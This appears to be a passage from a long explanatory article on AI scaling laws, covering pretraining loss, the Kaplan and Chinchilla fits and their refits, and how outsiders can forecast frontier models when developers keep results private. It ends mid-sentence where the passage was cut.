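# Private scaling results at AI companies and what public scaling research can still forecast

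## What scaling laws predict and which results developers keep private

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size and to the amount of computing power and data used to train it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use scaling laws to estimate how good a very large model will be before they pay to train it. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they have in mind. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential set of these laws in 2020. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) now keep most of their curves private. Outsiders who want to forecast what the next models will be able to do have to rely on the older published laws, academic experiments and the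 few internal figures that the companies release.

### Next-token loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The model after pretraining, before any later training, is called the base model.

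Developers judge a base model by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that token. The model's loss is the average over every token in a test text. If a text had four tokens to predict and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, the negative logarithms would be 0.36, 0.69, 1.20 and 1.39, and the loss would be their average, 0.91. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity. Its exponential is the perplexity, here e^0.91 or about 2.48, which means that the model's uncertainty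 was, on average, equivalent to choosing between about two and a half equally likely tokens.

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in what models can do, so a forecast of loss is only a first step in forecasting a model's abilities. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91 on its current main test set, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) each model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Yet on a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

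A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Developers use held-out data, meaning text that they kept out of training, because a model can score well on a passage by memorising it. Unseen text is hard to find when the training data include much of the public internet, so OpenAI uses its own unpublished code. An OpenAI speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of online notes, called the internal codebase "a very good held out" and mentioned a company joke that a model is its monorepo loss, meaning its loss on the single repository that holds all of the company's code. The choice is sensible, but outsiders cannot run the same test. They also cannot directly compare one company's loss with another's, because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which changes the score. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this difficulty in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure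 of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

### Compute and the shape of the curve

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. It can be closely estimated from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. For each token, the model multiplies by every parameter and adds up the products, which takes about 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about 4N more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore counted about 6N operations per token, or C ≈ 6ND for a whole run.

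The rule is accurate enough for most purposes. Gopher, a 2021 model from the London laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's own fuller count was 5.76 × 10^23, about 14% more. An error of that size hardly matters to a forecaster, because loss changes so slowly with compute. In the fit that Kaplan and colleagues published, loss is proportional to compute to the power -0.05 when the developer chooses the model size well, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89. In the same paper, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided that data are plentiful.

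A pure power law of this kind cannot hold forever, because it would bring the loss towards zero, and text is not perfectly predictable. Later laws therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss, that no amount of scale removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard form as L(C) = L∞ + AC^-α, where L∞ is the irreducible loss and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Subtracting L∞ and taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope -α, which is easy to fit and tempting to extend.

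An example with invented numbers shows how much the floor matters. Suppose a developer has trained one model with a millionth of the compute it plans to use for the full-sized model and another with a ten-thousandth, and has measured losses of 1.79 and 1.35. If the floor is zero, the line through these points gives a loss of 0.77 for the full-sized model. If the floor is 0.60, it gives 0.90. The gap between these forecasts is wider than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's test, and the developer cannot tell from two small runs which forecast is right. It needs more runs, over a wide range of sizes, to see the bend in the curve that shows where the floor is.

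Training twenty small models, each with a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute, adds only 0.2% to the total compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once. So companies use small models to decide how large the final model should be, how much text to train it on and what learning rate to use. They also use the curve fitted to the small models' results to check that the final run is on track.

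Scaling laws may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes them as empirical regularities that have held across six orders of magnitude of model size and that developers and investors use in major spending decisions. It also notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

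### From published fits to a published success

The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues disclosed more than is usual today, enough for a competitor to plan a training run from it. It reported the fitted exponents and constants, the model sizes (768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers), the amounts of data (22 million to 23 billion tokens), the source of the text, the optimiser, and the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps large at first and smaller later. It also gave a formula for the best batch size, the amount of text a model should process between updates to its parameters.

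Several developers did something like that, but the plan turned out to be wrong about how to balance model size against training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for the same tenfold increase in compute.

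In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Within each budget they trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total compute stayed the same. For each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large train on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, drew a line through these minimums, and extended it to Gopher's budget, nearly 200 times the largest they had used for this method. They concluded that Gopher should have been about a quarter of its size and trained on about four times as much text. To test this, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of training compute as Gopher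 and outperformed it on a large range of tasks. From the same experiments they also fitted a formula for loss in terms of both N and D, whose constants other researchers later disputed.

Hoffmann and colleagues also attributed much of the discrepancy to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule. That team had used the same schedule for all its models, regardless of how much text each was trained on, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Outsiders can find an error like that only when a company publishes its training settings along with its scaling curve. Public research still widely uses these scaling laws, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces the exponents from 2020.

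The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a different sort of document. It announced that OpenAI had predicted the loss of its new flagship model with a scaling law of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models that it had trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test text came from the company's internal codebase, which was not in the training set. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run had started, without using any partial results from it, and stated that the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". It had picked loss as the thing to predict because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute.

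This is good evidence that one developer, with control of its own methods, could extrapolate over four orders of magnitude, but it is of little use for making another prediction. OpenAI did not publish the values of a, b or c. The chart shows the small models, the fitted line and GPT-4, but its horizontal axis gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. An outsider can therefore see the shape of the curve but not how many operations any point took. GPT-4 is at C = 1, where the formula reduces to a + c, so its loss can't be used to work out the exponent b. The vertical axis measures performance on code that nobody outside the company has. OpenAI also said it would give no further details about the model's architecture or size, hardware, training compute, data set construction or training method.

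There was a second prediction, about a skill this time. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model has to write short functions in the language Python, and the pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI proposed that the average of the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of compute:

-E[log(pass rate)] = αC^-k

The left-hand side behaves much like a loss, since it is zero when every attempt succeeds and grows as successes become rare. In another invented example, k is 0.2 and a model with a thousandth of the final compute solves a problem one time in ten, so the negative logarithm of its pass rate is 2.30. Increasing compute a thousandfold divides 2.30 by about 4, which leaves 0.58, a pass rate of 56%. A skill can therefore seem to arrive from almost nothing in a few years even though the logarithm of the pass rate changes smoothly.

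OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered its predictions, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose chart OpenAI published. Predictions for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

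The method leaves out the problems that forecasters usually care about most, the ones small models never solve. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes an enormous number of attempts to measure, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in the series could solve at least once. OpenAI hypothesised that the relationship holds for all the problems, but its test could not show this. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, earlier models had got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

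OpenAI published the prediction only after the outcome was known, in the same document. It wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped that this would become "a common goal in the field". More than three years later, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "labs rarely share this kind of data", referring only to losses, not predictions. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer of Anthropic.

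### Which results are missing

The constants of a current fit would be the most immediately useful results to have. With a, b and c, an outsider who had estimated a coming model's compute, say from the number of chips in a data centre, could use the formula to predict its loss. The published constants are not substitutes. Kaplan and colleagues warned that theirs depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and so have no fundamental meaning. The exponent applies somewhat better to other models, but the effect of small errors in it grows over a long extrapolation. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of -0.05 leaves 63% of the reducible loss and an exponent of -0.06 leaves 58%.

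Even a forecaster with the right constants would want a record of past predictions and outcomes to judge how far to trust those constants. Ten such pairs from different runs would show the typical error, whether it grows with the distance of the extrapolation, and whether losses tend to fall above or below the predicted line. The forecaster could then put a range around the next forecast. The public has the GPT-4 case, a successful prediction that OpenAI chose to publish. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the losses that OpenAI released in November 2026 for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, but the release included no predictions to compare them with.

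Developers also fit scaling laws to choices other than size, such as how much of the training text should be code, scientific papers or ordinary web pages, and what learning rate suits a model a thousand times larger than the one tested. A company that has measured how each choice affects loss at several scales can train a better model with the same compute. A forecaster would use such results to calculate a compute multiplier, which is the number of times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one, and would increase the compute estimate accordingly.

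Better data may have contributed more to training efficiency than better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public text datasets, with a representative recipe and a dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The exact ratio may not hold at the frontier, because they used at most 10^19 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than Gopher, and tested the models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. But if the balance is similar there, an outsider who follows the published literature on model design and ignores what companies do with their text is missing the larger source of efficiency gains.

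After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of RL. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Even a perfect forecast of loss could not have predicted that difference. To do so, a forecaster would want a curve of task performance against RL compute for base models of several strengths, which would show how much a given base model can still gain and when further RL stops being worthwhile.

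Failed runs are perhaps the results developers are least likely to disclose, and a curve drawn only through finished and released models leaves out whatever went wrong. OpenAI's published losses fell slowly until early 2026 and then much faster. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly reflects a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Forecasters should not extend the steep part of the curve if it is a one-off recovery, but extending it is reasonable if OpenAI's methods began to improve faster. OpenAI's records of its failed runs would largely settle the question, but outsiders have to rely on executives' remarks and estimates of how long a training run takes.

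Academic groups cannot replace these private results by running the experiments themselves, at least not near the frontier. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, notes that a developer's research compute covers experiments as well as final training runs. Its figures for OpenAI in 2024, which it calls quite uncertain, are $3 billion of compute to train models and another $1 billion that it lists as research compute.

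### The commercial reason

In 2023, OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding technical details. The safety concern has some merit, since details that help forecasters also help anyone who wants to build a powerful model without precautions. OpenAI said it would share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

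The competitive reason for keeping results private is the easier one to see. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he accepted this disadvantage for the sake of shared safety standards. A loss curve reflects the combined quality of a company's data, model design and algorithms, which is why the frontier laboratories had long treated it as their most sensitive research secret, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

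A fitted law would reveal more than a loss does. A rival who learns that a competitor's loss is 0.76 knows only that it is behind, but one who gets the data-mixture law behind that number can start to catch up without paying for the experiments. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that a frontier company may keep innovations in algorithms and data from spreading to the rest of the industry, and that smaller developers may then catch up more slowly. This reasoning suggests that companies would release outcomes first and methods last, if at all, and so far they have. OpenAI plotted its 2026 model losses by calendar date, and Raschka, who praised the release as rare transparency, said he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. The public has even less information about Anthropic's models. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect and Kaplan's co-lead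 on the 2020 paper, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less. This is only an upper limit, so a forecaster who wants to place those models on a curve still has to guess how much compute each one used.

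## Choosing a published law for pretraining loss and checking its fit

An outsider who wants to predict the loss of an upcoming model needs a formula with known constants. The usual choice is the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla experiments, because it takes both model size and the amount of training text as inputs and all five of its constants are public. The constants need care, because when other researchers refitted the formula to the same training runs, its forecast for a frontier-sized model changed by more than the total improvement that further scaling could still bring under the new constants.

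### The Chinchilla formula

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text, its inherent unpredictability. A/N^α is the loss that a model adds because it has only N parameters, however well its developer trains it. B/D^β is the loss that comes from stopping after D tokens, which limits both what the model has seen and how many times the training algorithm has updated it.

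The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2^-0.34, or 0.79, and doubling the text multiplies the third by 0.82. Because the terms add, more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other. A model with a billion parameters and unlimited text would still have a loss of 1.69 + 0.35, or 2.04.

A developer can use the same formula to divide a compute budget between model size and text. For a fixed C = 6ND, the loss is lowest where a 1% larger model would lower it as much as 1% more text, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

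Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula's five constants to the final losses of their roughly 400 models. They scored each error with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few unusual runs don't dominate the fit.

### Why the 2020 and 2022 papers disagreed about model size

The 2020 advice to put most extra compute into model size means growing the model as C^0.73 and the text as only C^0.27, where C is training compute. The three methods in the 2022 Chinchilla paper gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. For 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 rule recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the first Chinchilla method 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The gap between the recommendations widens with compute. At 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the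 2020 exponent gives a model with about 24 trillion parameters trained on 0.8 trillion tokens, whereas the 2022 exponent gives one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens.

Two groups traced the causes in 2024. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, reports that Porian and colleagues reproduced both results by changing a few choices: which parameters to count, how to raise the learning rate at the start of training (the warmup) and lower it afterwards (the decay), and how to set other hyperparameters (settings a developer picks before training, such as the batch size). Pearce and Song also pointed to how parameters and compute were counted.

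These choices matter most in small models, and many of the 2020 runs had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the Chinchilla runs had more than 500 million. The clearest example is whether the parameter count includes the large tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, whose size depends mainly on the vocabulary. In the smallest model trained in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the output table holds 3.2 million of 3.5 million counted parameters, or 93%. In the largest, it holds 52 million of 270 million, or 19%. Leaving these tables out makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does. Warmup has a similar effect, because a warmup of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one.

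It is less clear how much learning rate decay contributed. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the 2020 learning rate schedule for much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues include decay in their list of the causes Porian identified, but Lourie and colleagues leave it out of theirs. In their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues could recognise a scaling law without decay, although decay made it far more precise.

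### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

The constants in the formula, which is the third Chinchilla method, implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The other two methods implied about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to learn why. DeepMind had not released its losses, so the team, at Epoch AI, recovered them from a chart in the paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss, to within about 0.01. This produced 245 runs. They set aside five with unusually high losses, in which the models had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

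L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The best ratio under these constants is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the three Chinchilla methods now agree. This agreement is a better reason to prefer the refit than its closer match to the data points, since a formula with five adjustable constants will always best match the data used to fit it.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes behind the original values. First, the Chinchilla paper rounds β to 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the DeepMind team averaged the prediction errors over all the runs when it should have summed them. The search algorithm stops when further steps bring too little improvement, and averaging made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the algorithm stopped before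 reaching the best values. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

The early stop also explains why the original paper reported such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. They estimated a realistic range by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 4,000 random samples from their 240 runs, with repeats allowed within each sample, and refitting the formula to every sample. This gave a standard error of 0.02 on the exponent and 0.03 on E. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, even the advice on model size becomes vague, because the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The ratio may also depend on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 result from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

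### A forecast for one trillion parameters

Suppose an outsider believes that a company is about to train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule this takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The constants printed in the Chinchilla paper give

1.69 + 406.4/(10^12)^0.34 + 410.7/(2 × 10^13)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.077 = 1.80

and the refitted constants give

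1.817 + 482.01/(10^12)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(2 × 10^13)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.032 + 0.028 = 1.88

More scale could lower the loss by at most another 0.11 under the printed constants and 0.06 under the refitted ones. The printed constants give a forecast of 1.80, which is below the floor in the refitted formula, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would bring a model of this kind down to that loss. Increasing compute tenfold from here, with equal growth in model size and text, would lower the loss by 0.03 under the printed constants and 0.02 under the refitted ones.

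Nobody could have noticed this by looking at ordinary-sized models. The table compares the forecasts with those for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes a millionth of the compute and is well within the range of the original runs. The last row uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues got when they kept the five unusual runs.

| Constants | Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Loss at 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | Removable part of the larger model's loss |
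|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 2.58 | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 2.53 | 1.79 | 0.10 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 2.53 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 2.53 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

Apart from the rounded version, the formulas agree to within about 0.001 on the small model, but their predictions for the large one range from 1.79 to 1.94. In the middle of the data, a formula with a low floor and a data term that shrinks slowly gives the same loss as one with a high floor and a data term that shrinks fast, and only much larger runs could show which is right. Five of the 245 runs are enough to change the forecast by 0.06.

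By comparison, the old disagreement over model size has a smaller effect on the forecast. If the company followed the 2020 advice and trained a 24-trillion-parameter model on 0.8 trillion tokens, the refitted formula would predict a loss of 1.92 instead of 1.88.

All these forecasts are for a model trained as DeepMind trained its models in 2022, using DeepMind's tokenizer and MassiveText, its mixture of web pages, books, news and code. The shares and repetition counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list imply that MassiveText held about 2.4 trillion tokens, so a run of 20 trillion would go through it more than eight times. None of the runs used to fit the formula went through the whole corpus even once, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other collections, one of web text and one of code, and the exponents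 for model size were 0.50 and 0.53. The advice on dividing compute therefore carries over fairly well to other data, but the predicted loss does not, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

### How much detail other published laws leave out

Besiroglu and colleagues could check the Chinchilla constants only because DeepMind had published a chart precise enough to measure. Few papers offer even that much. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, covering images, speech and games as well as language, and counted how many reported each thing that a reader would need to repeat the work:

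| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of how the models were evaluated | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| The measured scores or the saved models | 17 |

Some published laws are better documented than the two that forecasters use most. According to the survey, neither the 2020 paper nor the Chinchilla paper came with code, scores or saved models. Only 13 of the 51 papers surveyed trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most of the papers that reported how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50.

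Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist. The first part covers the formula's variables, its origin and its assumptions about how the variables interact. The second covers how many models the researchers trained, the models' sizes, how much text they were trained on and whether any of it was repeated, how the researchers counted parameters and compute, and how they chose hyperparameters. The third covers which saved versions of each model they measured, on what text, and whether they smoothed or interpolated the results. The fourth covers the fitting method, its starting values, any runs the researchers excluded and any test of the finished law.

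To show that the items on the list matter, they refitted scaling laws many times, changing one choice at a time. They used the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Some choices, such as replacing an exact count of operations with 6ND, made no visible difference. Others changed the conclusion. When they kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law put the best ratio below 18 for large budgets, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it put the best ratio above 22. A study that tests only ratios near the expected optimum is therefore likely to confirm that expectation.

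Starting values can mislead in the same way, because the search for the five constants often settles near where it began. A replication that starts from the published constants is therefore weak evidence for them. When Li and colleagues started from the published Chinchilla constants, they recovered them almost exactly from the Chinchilla data, even though a search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit.

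One of the survey's negative results deserves some doubt. When the survey tried to fit the formula from the 2020 paper, the optimal amount of training data kept coming out as a single token. The survey suggests that missing details in that paper may be partly to blame. There may be a simpler explanation, because the survey prints two of the formula's fractions upside down. The 2020 formula contains N_c/N and D_c/D, where N_c and D_c are constants, so a shortage of either input limits performance. With the fractions inverted, a fit in which loss falls with scale lets one input replace the other entirely, and the best plan is to spend everything on one of them. If the survey's code contains the same error, the failed fit is not evidence for or against the 2020 law.

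### Fitting laws to very small models

Published laws usually come from training runs that cost far more than an outsider can afford, so it would be useful to fit them with much smaller runs. The survey found that predictions changed a great deal when the fit included only models with up to about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that the problem is poor tuning rather than small size itself.

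They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, checked their choices on models with 67 and 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. They trained more than 800 models at each of the four smallest sizes, with random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and warmup length. They then fitted the formula to the best result for each model size and amount of text.

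The number of combinations at each size mattered a great deal. With 4, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64 the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The method of counting parameters mattered much less, at least for predicting loss. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, and choosing hyperparameters separately for each amount of text cut it by half.

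Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of training settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Bits per character is a measure that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. A researcher who tries four combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of a near-best result with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. This makes the small models look worse than they are, so the curve through the results is too steep.

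This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who recommend using one fixed learning rate, or a simple rule for setting it, because searching for the best rate made their fits less stable. But their search was coarse, with each learning rate twice the one before. They suspect that the true optimum often fell between the values they tried, so that each model missed it by a different amount. If so, a coarse search adds noise that either a fixed rule or a thorough search would avoid. Someone judging a published law therefore needs to know how many combinations of settings were tried at each model size, not just that the learning rate was tuned.

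A thorough search is feasible at this scale. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, and one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Even so, these experiments do not give an outsider a forecast for the frontier. Going from 34 million to 268 million parameters multiplies model size by eight and compute by about 64. The largest test models used a little over 10^19 FLOP, and the trillion-parameter example would need nearly ten million times as much. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss.

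Lourie and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Transformers contain layers that keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale, and these can go before or after each main processing step. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to each version. When each law had its own floor, the laws predicted that the "after" version would overtake the "before" version at sizes larger than any they had tested. When both laws shared a floor, the "before" version stayed ahead. They preferred the "before" version, partly because it did better near the data, where the laws are most reliable. Small runs like these are good for choosing between two designs, but they leave E, the largest part of a frontier forecast, almost unknown.

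### When the line bends

Fitting the constants more carefully does not help if the formula has the wrong shape. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that theirs might. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their results, the lines gave different predictions at large scale, and the pattern suggested that the best models might be even smaller than they had recommended. They left the curvature in their results for later work.

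Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, trace such bends to both training text and model size. Training text is a mixture, and a model learns some parts of it faster than others. The fast parts account for much of the early improvement, but little of them remains to be learned at large scale, where further improvement depends mainly on the slow parts. In their theory, the error from limited model size is also a sum of parts that shrink at different rates as the model grows, so they replace A/N^α with three such terms, each with its own exponent. They prove that if the exponents differ among the size terms or among the kinds of text, the best split of compute between model size and text changes as the budget grows.

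A law with more terms is harder to fit, because over a narrow range of sizes two power laws with similar exponents look almost the same. Zhao and Ren get a starting estimate from the differences between losses, which removes the floor from the calculation. In an invented example, models of three sizes, each ten times the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25, so the drops are 0.50 and 0.25. If the drops keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 0.25 and the floor is 2.00. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the losses. If the third loss were 2.26, the estimated floor would be 2.04.

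They tested the method on Pythia, a public family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their predictions for held-out models missed by 5.89% on average, and by 10.22% on a second version of the family trained on text without duplicates. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, they started with a model-size exponent of 0.67, estimated from small pilot runs and close to the 2020 value of 0.73. Their corrections lowered it to 0.56 and then 0.53. The better correction removed 76.4% of the regret, which is the penalty for dividing a large budget according to the fitted law instead of optimally.

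The corrected exponent helps a company divide its budget, but the accuracy on Pythia is less helpful for forecasting frontier models. A 5.89% error on a loss of 1.88 would be 0.11, nearly twice the removable loss in the refitted forecast. The model in that example also has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model.

### Checks to run on a published fit

The first check compares the target with the range of the fitted runs, separately for model size, amount of training text and compute. The largest models behind the Chinchilla formula had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used about 500 billion tokens. The trillion-parameter example has about 60 times as many parameters and 40 times as many tokens, so it needs at least 2,500 times the compute of any run in the fit. The target's ratio of tokens to parameters should also lie inside the tested range, with runs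 on both sides of it. If the paper provides its data, another check is to refit the formula without the smallest models. A large change in the exponents points to a bend in the curve or to trouble with the small runs.

Poor tuning is the most likely problem of that kind. A good paper reports the number of hyperparameter combinations tried at each model size, which should be highest for the smallest models. It should also state whether the learning rate fell to a low value by the end of every run, and whether the parameter count includes the vocabulary tables, because a forecaster has to count the target model's parameters the same way.

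A law should then predict the loss of a larger model that was left out of the fit. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 but did not publish the constants. Chinchilla's win over Gopher supports the advice on dividing compute but does not test the values of E, A and B. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. An outsider can run a partial test on the recovered data by fitting the formula to the runs that used less compute and predicting the loss of those that used the most.

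The forecast also needs an uncertainty interval. The errors in the five constants are correlated, since a higher floor E goes with a faster-shrinking data term, so treating them as independent gives the wrong interval. A better method is to refit the law to thousands of resampled sets of runs, calculate the target model's loss each time, and report the spread. For the trillion-parameter model, most of the uncertainty comes from E, and two standard errors on E are 0.06. That gives a range of roughly 1.82 to 1.94, which doesn't account for a possible bend in the curve or for better training methods than DeepMind had in 2022.

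## Allowing for training methods that outsiders cannot see

Since DeepMind trained the Chinchilla models in 2022, companies have changed the design of their models, the training text and the algorithms that adjust the parameters, but they have published only some of these changes. A forecaster has to estimate how much extra compute would match the effect of the hidden improvements. Public estimates of the gain range from about 1.6-fold to tenfold a year.

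### Constant multipliers and changes of slope

The constants of a scaling law depend on everything about a training recipe except its scale, so a law fitted to one combination of architecture, data and optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) may not hold for another. In the simple form L(C) = E + AC^-α, where E is the irreducible loss, a better recipe could lower the coefficient A, raise the exponent α, or both.

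If the new recipe makes each operation worth M operations of the old one at every scale, the law becomes

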